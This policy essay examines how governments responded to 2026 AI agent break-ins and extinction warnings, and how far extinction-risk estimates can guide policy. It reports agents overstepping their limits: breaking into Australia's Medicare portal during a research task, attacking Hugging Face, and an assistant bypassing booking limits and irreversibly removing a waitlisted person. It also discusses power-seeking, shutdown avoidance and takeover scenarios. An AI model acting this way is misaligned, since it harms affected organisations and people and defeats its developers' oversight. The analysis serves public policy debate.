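Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, when both were in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. Albanese told reporters that the company had taken "way too long" and that its method of notification was also unacceptable, according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI* (2026). He set up a taskforce to investigate, review other AI-related cyber incidents and consider whether anyone had committed a crime. Within a week the government also ordered departments to urgently review the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

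On 10 November, 47 days after making the breach public, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of the Rapid Review and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes significant penalties for developers that break safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents "rapidly". The existing AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) says the rules would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia and would also require them to report misaligned behaviour.

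The government may also create a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model did harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Australia's main offence of unauthorised access to data requires that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, which is hard to prove when a model acted against its developer's wishes. Several Australian experts called for OpenAI to be prosecuted, but it is not clear that the company broke any law. The new offence would close this gap, although courts would have to decide what steps are reasonable in a field with few settled standards.

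None of this is law yet, though the government plans legislation for 2027. The recommendations call for officials to "consider" mandatory reporting but create no duty and set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people capable of testing models and investigating incidents.

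The Rapid Review also proposes attracting AI developers' research and training to Australia to give the government more leverage over them. That could work if a company had costly facilities in the country that it did not want to risk. But doing so could also make ministers more reluctant to punish a company that employs many Australians.

### Did the break-ins work as warnings?

Anthony Albanese was planning to regulate AI before he knew about the breach. He gave a speech on the subject, *AI in Australia's interests* (2026), on 15 July, and his media release that month quoted an assistant minister who wanted a "clear and enforceable social licence for AI". The breach probably influenced the contents of the planned legislation. By 25 September, mandatory breach reporting was among the options for the 2027 laws, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI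 bot breaches health system* (2026).

A breach at home seems to have moved Australian officials much more than one abroad. The order to review old systems came ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but only five days after Albanese announced one in Australia. The European Commission sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, while California's law did not change.

The largest publicly known change in spending was at OpenAI. In the autumn the company was spending more than $500,000 a day searching its records for further incidents. Kwon said the share of its computing power devoted to alignment had risen substantially, to a "low double-digit percentage".

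Ministers' language changed less than the headlines suggested. In September, Marles called the breach "a warning about the technology being developed without safeguards", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). In November, he said Australians should have "an enormous sense of confidence" in the country's cybersecurity protections, which is hard to reconcile with Kwon's evidence that the government might never have found the breach by itself. Between those statements, the Signals Directorate called AI an "unprecedented" threat, but it was mainly worried about hackers and foreign governments deliberately using AI, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026).

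### Real danger or errors in testing?

There is a good case that these were limited mistakes. Developers were running unreleased models without their usual safeguards, and in several cases had accidentally connected them to the internet. The obvious remedy is better isolation, and OpenAI has since tightened its network restrictions and monitoring. Marles said that the Medicare data "was not sitting behind a particularly high fence", and Kwon called the break-in "not super-sophisticated". The incidents were also rare. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, with at most about one notified organisation per ten million runs.

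But a company that runs its agents billions of times can harm many organisations even at that rate. The Medicare case is also more worrying than the others in one respect, because nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. It was working on an ordinary research question and broke in when it could not find the answer. In the Hugging Face and Anthropic tests, the models were supposed to attack something and chose or reached the wrong target. The Rapid Review expects more such incidents and notes that even the developers do not know the full extent of the risks.

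Some experts worried more about people misusing the same abilities. Geoff Webb, a data scientist at Monash University, told SBS News in *'Literally terrifying'* that he was frightened by what a malicious actor could do with the models in the Hugging Face case. Isolating tests better would do little to prevent such misuse.

The limited-error view is right about the harm so far. Four leading developers had such accidents within months, which suggests that isolating tests properly is harder than it sounds. Agents have also misbehaved outside tests. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned about an AI assistant that a customer had asked to book gym classes. The assistant got around the limit on how far ahead customers could book. It also removed someone else from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

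## The extinction warnings of September 2026 and how officials answered them

On 8 September 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic were still dealing with their agents' break-ins, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned of a much graver danger. Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at the two companies, wrote on X that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. Coxon said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). President Trump called the danger a hoax within a week. In early December, AI safety bills were still in congressional committees.

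### Insiders agree in public

Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making models behave as intended, agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans at ">10% within the next decade" (Scribner, 2026, *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*). He also said that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade was "not unreasonable". Experts dispute how much such numbers mean, but officials could no longer dismiss the warning as coming only from outsiders.

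On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development. He pointed to AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, and to the swarm of OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes both men.

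Their evidence was much better for the smaller danger than for extinction. The break-ins had shown that agents sometimes ignore limits and that developers may not notice for weeks. The claim that such failures could lead to human extinction depended on the judgement of people who build the models.

### "Hoax", "self-police" and "take that seriously"

Trump told reporters on 10 September that he had no concerns about extinction: "No, I don't have any." He worried about losing to China and put the American lead at about a year, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*. On 14 September, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" on his Truth Social account. He also complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

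Some of Trump's allies had already called the panic manufactured. David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. He and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) linked to the coming elections and the growing threat from open-source AI (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*).

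The administration was less united than Trump's posts implied. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) relays a report in *The Atlantic* that Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, seemed open to regulation. Howard Lutnick, who had signed the order against Anthropic's models in June, wanted the federal government not to interfere.

House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 15 September that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. He said companies that wanted to slow down should do so, because "they can self-police, they can self-regulate", but that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, rejected the word "hoax" but also wanted industry to take the lead. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes both men. Fortune reports that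 Senator Bernie Sanders accepted the warnings, stressing that AI developers themselves admit the danger.

European officials were more receptive. The European Commission called for global rules and later said it already had "everything in place" to enforce its own. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that when people in AI companies are very worried, "you have to take that seriously". But he thought the "logical loops" needed to turn present risks into an existential one were "quite significant and severe", according to Ahmed (2026) in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*.

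### Many bills and no vote

Members of Congress had plenty of proposals to choose from. These are some of the main ones under discussion in mid-September.

| Sponsors | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| **Reps. Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D)** | Require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and limit state laws on AI |
| **Sens. Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D)** | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers that include loss of control |
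| **Reps. Lieu (D) and Moran (R)** | Require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns |
| **Sen. Kennedy (R)** | Require a kill switch |
| **Sen. Sanders (independent)** | Pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence |
| **Sens. Thune (R) and Klobuchar (D)** | Not yet published, but based on their earlier bill on AI innovation and accountability |

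None of the proposals had enough support to pass. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on theirs, as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. But John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, did not expect any proposal to reach a vote in the short time left before the November elections. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September. By the end of the month, the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

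The elections changed the prospects for AI regulation more than the warnings had. Democrats will take control of both houses in January 2027. Two House Democrats and a Republican have started the first congressional caucus on AI safety. Democratic Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a joint committee like the one that oversaw nuclear technology starting in 1946, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

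### Earlier predictions of doom

On 21 September Trump wrote that the people warning about AI were the "same people" who had said global warming would kill everyone within twelve years. He added that the planet had been cooling. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reports that NASA, under Trump's own administration, rejects that claim. Coxon, Hubinger and Hinton are AI researchers, not climate campaigners.

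A more careful official could argue for doubt without mentioning the climate. Many forecasts of catastrophe have come to little, including those of a swine flu pandemic in 1976 and a general breakdown in 2000. It is therefore reasonable to doubt a new one until its evidence sets it apart, but the official still has to look at that evidence. Reagan's economists had heard false alarms from environmentalists before, yet they supported the ozone treaty after doing the calculation themselves.

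Past failed predictions are also weaker evidence about extinction than about smaller disasters. Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so every such prediction on record has failed, and would have failed whether the dangers were tiny or large. Shorter-term forecasts are a better test of the people who make them. If AI agents are nowhere near able to take over the internet by September 2027, officials will have good reason to discount Amodei's next warning.

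### Who gains from the alarm?

Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when the warnings appeared. Sceptics have long suspected that AI companies talk about threats to humanity to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon, who had just given up his job, denied that his fears were a "marketing stunt".

The more serious accusation is that a company engages in regulatory capture by frightening officials into adopting rules that its rivals cannot afford to follow. Sacks had accused Anthropic of this well before September. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman, made a related complaint after Amodei promised to campaign for strong guardrails. Massie said technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote.

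Trump, by contrast, asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". If the rules would ruin Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies are not seeking them for profit, so Trump and Sacks cannot both be right about the same rules.

Some evidence counts against the capture theory. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts smaller companies from most of its duties, so it puts little burden on small rivals. AI companies have also usually lobbied for lighter rules, as they did over the EU's AI Act. But some rules would favour Anthropic and OpenAI. Strict limits on publishing model weights, for example, would hurt developers of open models and protect companies that keep their weights secret.

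Opponents of regulation have interests too. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, agreed with Trump that the alarm was excessive when the two spoke by phone in front of a conference audience.

Officials readily believed the biologists who asked in 1974 to restrict their own research, partly because little money was at stake. The same request from companies about to sell shares deserves more suspicion. Officials therefore have good reason to get their evidence from people the companies do not pay, and to write the rules themselves, but the companies' financial interest is not evidence that the danger is small.

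### The lead over China

This objection is harder to answer because it could hold even if the danger were real. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, the world might get equally dangerous models a little later, from a country Washington has less influence over. Scribner calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone benefits if all slow down but anyone who slows down alone falls behind.

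Whether the race with China is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous leaders think it is. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side's best outcome is to race while the other slows down. But a president who thought there was a substantial chance of killing everyone even if only the United States raced would prefer both sides to slow down. The main obstacle would then be checking that China kept its promise. Officials who cite China as a reason to keep racing have therefore usually already judged how great the danger is, even if they do not say so.

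If American developers lead by a year, as Trump's figure has it, they could stop for three months and still be about nine months ahead. They would lose less of their lead if Chinese developers partly depend on copying American models. A pause with no end date would use up the lead.

Amodei, who published a plan for legislation in November, accepts much of the objection. He said he would be open to a verifiable, "truly global" pause, but thought China was unlikely to join one. Otherwise, he would have democracies slow down under strong regulation while holding China back by controlling chip exports, stopping companies from copying models and improving security at AI laboratories. Newsweek quotes this position, which answers the fear of losing the lead but could also make China less willing to cooperate.

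Less than two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump met Xi Jinping at a summit in Washington that ended on 25 September. They agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits", with a meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's one-page statement also gave few details, according to Wu (2026) in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*.

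News of the Medicare breach reached Australia's leaders late partly because OpenAI sent it to an inbox for tips from the public. A hotline between Washington and Beijing could fail in a similar way if nobody has agreed when to use it. The announced terms do nothing to slow AI development, but the agreement weakens the claim that China will not discuss the risks at all.

### Present harms, and countries that build no frontier models

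Narayan said he was "much more focused on risks today", including cyberattacks, the spread of tools that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and models that exceed their instructions. Critics of extinction warnings go further and argue that the warnings distract officials from such problems. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, made a similar point about the law, writing that debates about new laws should not distract from the fact that existing laws already apply to AI companies.

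Extinction warnings probably distract officials somewhat, since their time is limited, but there is little sign that the subject had crowded out others. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the AI safety think tank CeSIA, reports that "cyber" appears in 518 of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on governing AI, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. Even in September, when extinction was in the headlines, the AI measure closest to passing Congress concerned electricity costs.

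Much of the work also serves both purposes. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argues that governments should want to monitor AI's abilities and prepare for crises whatever they think of extreme risks. Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* gives the example of AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure. The distraction argument is more persuasive against a measure such as a ban on superintelligence, which would do little about fraud or biased software.

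Governments give more weight to present needs in countries that have no frontier AI companies. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) hand-graded 35 speeches, press releases and statements by African governments and the African Union, along with the AI strategies of 13 countries and the Union. All 13 national strategies put heavy emphasis on development, but only Nigeria's and Morocco's scored high on safety, and six scored low. Governments mostly discussed near-term risks, such as disinformation, privacy and lost jobs, and gave little attention to the concentration of power or the dangers of increasingly capable frontier models.

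This could be sensible prioritisation, since a government short of hospitals and electricity may regard AI safety as a luxury that can wait. Iluobe and Selvan think this explanation has some merit but is incomplete. Some of the harms have already occurred, as in Kenya's 2022 election, when altered audio clips helped to inflame ethnic tensions. They add that large technology companies influence governments' priorities.

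Their sample is small and covers what governments say in public, which may differ from what they do. It also doesn't show how much an African government could do to prevent extinction. Laws passed in Zambia or Senegal can't slow a developer in California, so it is reasonable for those governments to spend most of their effort on other issues. Their countries would still suffer in a global catastrophe, and supporting international rules would cost them far less than building a testing agency.

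### The price of sounding strange

Trump mocked the warning as a story about robots "marching into our Cities", according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). Even a sympathetic official has reason to be careful about repeating the warning. Colleagues may laugh, other crises also need attention, and the warning will look foolish if the official acts and nothing happens.

The head of CeSIA estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. At least a third of the policymakers the CeSIA head had met at international forums did not know that serious people thought there was a big problem. By mid-2026, 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), up from a handful in early 2023, but only about three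 were pushing for safety at some personal sacrifice. These are mostly a campaigner's impressions, and the essay discloses a conflict of interest, since it argues for more of CeSIA's work.

Its account of self-censorship is more persuasive because it is partly a confession. About ten campaign groups, most of which had signed a public call for limits on AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation that named no specific risk. The groups feared that officials would stop reading if they saw a risk they disagreed with. CeSIA declined to sign, but had earlier removed the page about risks from its website. When even campaigners avoid the subject, officials hear about it less often and find it stranger when they do.

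Narayan objected that the argument was missing steps, which is a fair complaint. Coxon wrote that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and to "acquire real power and resources". An official would need a much fuller account of how that leads to everyone's death before being able to check it. The strangeness of a warning, however, is a poor reason to doubt it, since the rapid spread of Covid-19 was also hard to picture before it happened.

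### Doubting the danger or doubting the remedy

These objections often appear together, but they support different conclusions. Failed predictions and missing steps are reasons to doubt the danger, while the race with China is an argument against one remedy, an American slowdown. The companies' self-interest is a reason to be wary of both their testimony about the danger and the rules they propose.

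In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026), the writer Michael Lind argues that AI is a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce and defence, so governments should rely mainly on the laws for each field and amend them where necessary. He notes that Khan and Trump, who rarely agree, both favour existing law. On 19 September Trump wrote that his government would be "looking for BAD" and could use the courts to deal with it.

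This works well for a defective product, because the threat of a lawsuit gives its maker a reason to be careful and a court can compensate the victims, but it works badly for a catastrophe that leaves no courts. Prosecutors may also have to prove intent, which would be difficult in a case like the Medicare breach. Lutnick did use existing law to take two models offline within about a day in June, but only through a disputed reading of export rules.

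Johnson proposes that companies regulate themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work over safety concerns in the summer, then resumed it once they had new safeguards. But a longer pause would lose them ground to competitors, and Altman asked for government help with international coordination. Lind is also sceptical of self-regulation, because most of the successful examples its supporters cite come from industries that can do the public relatively little harm.

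A third factor is political convenience, which officials seldom admit to. Basu attributes Trump's enthusiasm for AI to what it offers him, including a booming stock market, huge construction projects and a race that America is winning. Trump's actions suggest that he takes some of the dangers seriously. He boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and he agreed to the incident channel with Xi. But he consistently rejects talk of extinction and new limits on the industry.

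Governments' interest in AI safety has changed quickly before. Britain called its 2023 meeting of world leaders the AI Safety Summit. By early 2025 the series had become the AI Action Summit, where Vice President JD Vance said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." Whittlestone suggests several reasons for the change, including changes of government and a stronger sense of competition, none of which is evidence that AI had become safer.

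Supporting regulation can also be convenient. In a Quinnipiac poll reported by Newsweek, 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Sanders said AI had been a major issue in the midterm campaign, but before September it barely appeared in most polls about voters' priorities, so politicians could ignore it with little political risk. Almost everyone can support "guardrails" while the word remains vague. The new Congress will have to decide whether it means publishing a safety framework, installing a kill switch or stopping development.

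## Whether estimates of extinction risk can guide policy

Evan Hubinger said in September 2026 that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, but officials had no way to check his estimate. If he is right, AI is probably the most urgent problem any government has. However, skilled forecasters have estimated the risk at well below 1%, and some researchers think officials should ignore such numbers.

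### Where the numbers come from

Most forecasters imagine how AI might kill everyone, judge how plausible that seems, and express that judgement as a percentage. Geoffrey Hinton put the chance at 10 to 20% in August 2026 but told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure is "just making a wild guess", as Scribner (2026) reports in *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

Others split the question into steps and multiply the probabilities. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a leading version by Joe Carlsmith, which has six steps: (1) by 2070, it becomes feasible to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals; (2) there are strong incentives to do so; (3) systems with the goals people intended are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use; (4) some of the flawed systems seek power over people; (5) they end up disempowering all of humanity;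 and (6) this is an existential catastrophe.

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Someone who gives every step 90% gets a total of 53%. At 60% per step the total is about 5%, and at 30% it is 0.07%. Ordinary differences of opinion about each step therefore produce totals that differ more than 700-fold.

The choice of average also matters. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. The ordinary average is about 5%, but the geometric mean, which suits quantities that multiply, is 1%. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates warns that ordinary averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and arrives at a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. That figure fairly describes the typical risk, but the ordinary average is right for decisions based on expected losses, because the more dangerous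 possibility accounts for nearly all of the expected loss.

### The tournament of 2022 and the survey of 2023

The most careful attempt to get better estimates of extinction risk was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about nearer events. They worked through four stages, with rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Forecasts for 2100 could not be checked in time to award prizes, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts.

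In a forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the organisers had hoped discussion would bring the two groups' estimates closer together, but it did not. The organisers' summary, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, gives medians of 6% and 1%, but these cover extinction from all causes. The forecasts closed a month before ChatGPT appeared.

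A year later, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

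The question didn't specify a date. It covered disempowerment as well as extinction, so a researcher who expected everyone to survive under the control of machines could still give a high estimate.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, was one of about 20,000 people invited to take part in the survey. He declined, partly because respondents had to assume for some questions that someone would eventually build a machine able to outperform people at every task (Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). A reader's comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) pointed out that only about 15% responded, and that researchers who were not worried may not have bothered. That could have inflated the result a good deal, but even if everyone who did not reply would have answered zero, the mean would still have been about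 2.4%. Katja Grace, who led the survey, thinks misunderstandings of its method have made it look weaker than it is. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* she wrote that the results of a 2024 round were "coming soon".

### The figures of 2026

The newer figures are mostly higher, but they come from different people answering different questions, so they do not show how far AI researchers as a whole have changed their minds since 2023.

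| Who gave the estimate | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Superforecasters, 2022** | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| **AI experts, 2022** | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
| **AI researchers, 2023** | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| **Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, 2026** | Much the same, if AI development goes on unimpeded | Median about 50% |
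| **272 experts surveyed by MIT and the University of Queensland** | Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 | 21.5% |
| **Evan Hubinger, Anthropic, 2026** | Death of all humans within ten years | More than 10% |

The Harvard audience chose to attend an event on the subject, so its answer mainly shows how much results depend on who attends. Among prominent individuals, Scribner lists Elon Musk at around 20%, Dario Amodei at 10 to 25% for a catastrophic outcome, and the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, used words instead of a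 number, describing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

Estimates also change as people repeat them. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but then restates it as "by 2030", which cuts ten years to about four. Professional forecasters can make similar mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute started an expert panel whose first three rounds covered AI progress, science and adoption (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025)). One question asked the experts to predict what share of the panel would later say that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. Their average answer was 23%, which the report first presented as the probability of the scenario itself. The institute corrected this after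 readers objected, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

Two surveys asked people what they wanted done, which may be more useful to a politician than risk estimates. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most of the national security professionals surveyed put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, supported that survey. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in the other survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

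### The argument for ignoring the numbers

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that officials should not use these estimates at all. An insurer can predict car accidents from records of many similar drivers, but there are no similar cases to count for extinction by AI. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are of very little help in predicting whether people would lose control of a superintelligent machine. Counting the deaths AI has already caused would not help either because, as titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, it would probably give a very low figure that applied only to today's technology.

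A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike that ended a civilisation, but astronomers can use physics and data on thousands of smaller impacts to estimate how often one should occur. Researchers have no such theory for AI, and Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, says they do not even have clear frameworks for thinking about what will probably happen if AI systems design their own successors.

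That leaves the forecaster's track record, which Narayanan and Kapoor show is of little use here. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so a one-in-a-million danger becomes 1 in 100, a 10,000-fold exaggeration. The two still score almost identically, because the exaggeration affects few events and changes the score very little on each. Telling them apart reliably would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

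They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. One common scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to err on the high side.

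Their last objection is political. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't meet this standard. Their example is a ban on publishing model weights, which would definitely burden particular companies and users to avert a speculative danger.

### Why refusing to estimate does not settle it

Governments already act on probabilities estimated by judgement. The advisers on swine flu in 1976 had more evidence than AI forecasters have, because there had been earlier pandemics. Their private estimates were still judgements, and keeping them out of the discussion did not make the decision more rigorous.

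An official who declines to estimate the risk of extinction still has to decide whether to take precautions, and that decision implies an estimate. Rejecting a precaution as too expensive means judging the danger too unlikely to justify the cost. If the official says so openly, other people can at least challenge that judgement.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay similarly argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, the two cannot know that restricting AI is unnecessary or, as they also claim, "likely to increase" the danger. They answer that anyone who wants to limit other people's freedom must carry the burden of proof. That principle is sound for most laws but weaker here, because a developer that risks a catastrophe imposes that risk on people who never agreed to it.

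In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus defends probabilities as a way to hold people accountable, since others can check who predicts AI progress well. This works for forecasts of progress but does not solve the problem of scoring forecasts of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no existing method can distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk. Their argument gives officials good reason to reject any policy that depends on that distinction, but it does not justify treating the risk as zero.

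### Does the underlying argument hold?

Britain's AI minister complained in September that the argument that AI could cause extinction required some large leaps. The philosopher Thorstad examines one of these leaps, the claim that AI systems will seek power. The usual argument for this claim, called instrumental convergence, is that an AI system can reach almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off. Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals. Money would help with many of his own, he says, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Extinction warnings depend on the much stronger claim that many AI systems would want power badly enough to accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

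Some defenders of that claim cite cases where training went wrong. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see learned to put a bucket over its head. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system that gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to test cancer drugs. Thorstad replies that the real examples mostly involve very simple systems, whereas language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether it would infect everyone to speed up cancer research, and it refused.

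Others rely on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simplified version, an agent can end up switched off or in any of three other states, and the four possible rewards are assigned at random. Being switched off is the best outcome in only one case in four, so most such agents would avoid it. Thorstad then replaces the "off" state with a sealed "Dreamland" of many harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep forever. If Dreamland has nine states, the best outcome lies there in nine cases out of twelve, so by the same reasoning most agents would shut themselves away in it. The theorem counts the goals an agent might have but does not show which ones training is likely to produce.

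This is a strong criticism of the argument as a proof, but the danger may still be probable without one. Carlsmith's version also requires only some AI systems to seek power over people, and a single sufficiently capable one might be enough. GPT-4o's refusal is weak evidence because it shows only what a model writes when asked. The OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026 while researching skin medicines could presumably have explained why breaking into government computers is wrong, but it broke in anyway. Thorstad could fairly answer that breaking into a portal is very far from disempowering humanity. The break-ins make his confidence in language models harder to share, but they do not provide the missing argument. His criticism also does not address people who deliberately use AI to make weapons.

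### What Britain's risk assessment leaves out

Official methods handle extinction risk badly. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment ranks threats by judged likelihood and impact. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), the assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and risks judged less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year.

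Both estimates exceed the likelihood rule's cut-off of 1 in 100,000 a year if the risk is spread evenly over time. The superforecasters' 0.38% over the 78 years to 2100 comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year, five times the cut-off. Hubinger's 10% in a decade comes to about 1 in 100 a year, a thousand times the cut-off. An even spread is a crude assumption, since most of the danger may lie in later years, when AI is more capable. But the other rule excludes anything expected in three or more years, however likely it is.

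The assessment needs some cut-off, or it would fill up with remote possibilities. But two years is too short for a danger that needs new legislation. California took nearly two years to get a disclosure law into force, and the EU took more than five years to reach enforcement.

Ranking a risk highly does not guarantee the right preparations. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's public risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the plans did not anticipate a virus that spreads before people feel ill. They argue that governments should plan around what they must be able to do in a crisis rather than which crisis is most likely.

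### Four thousand trillion dollars

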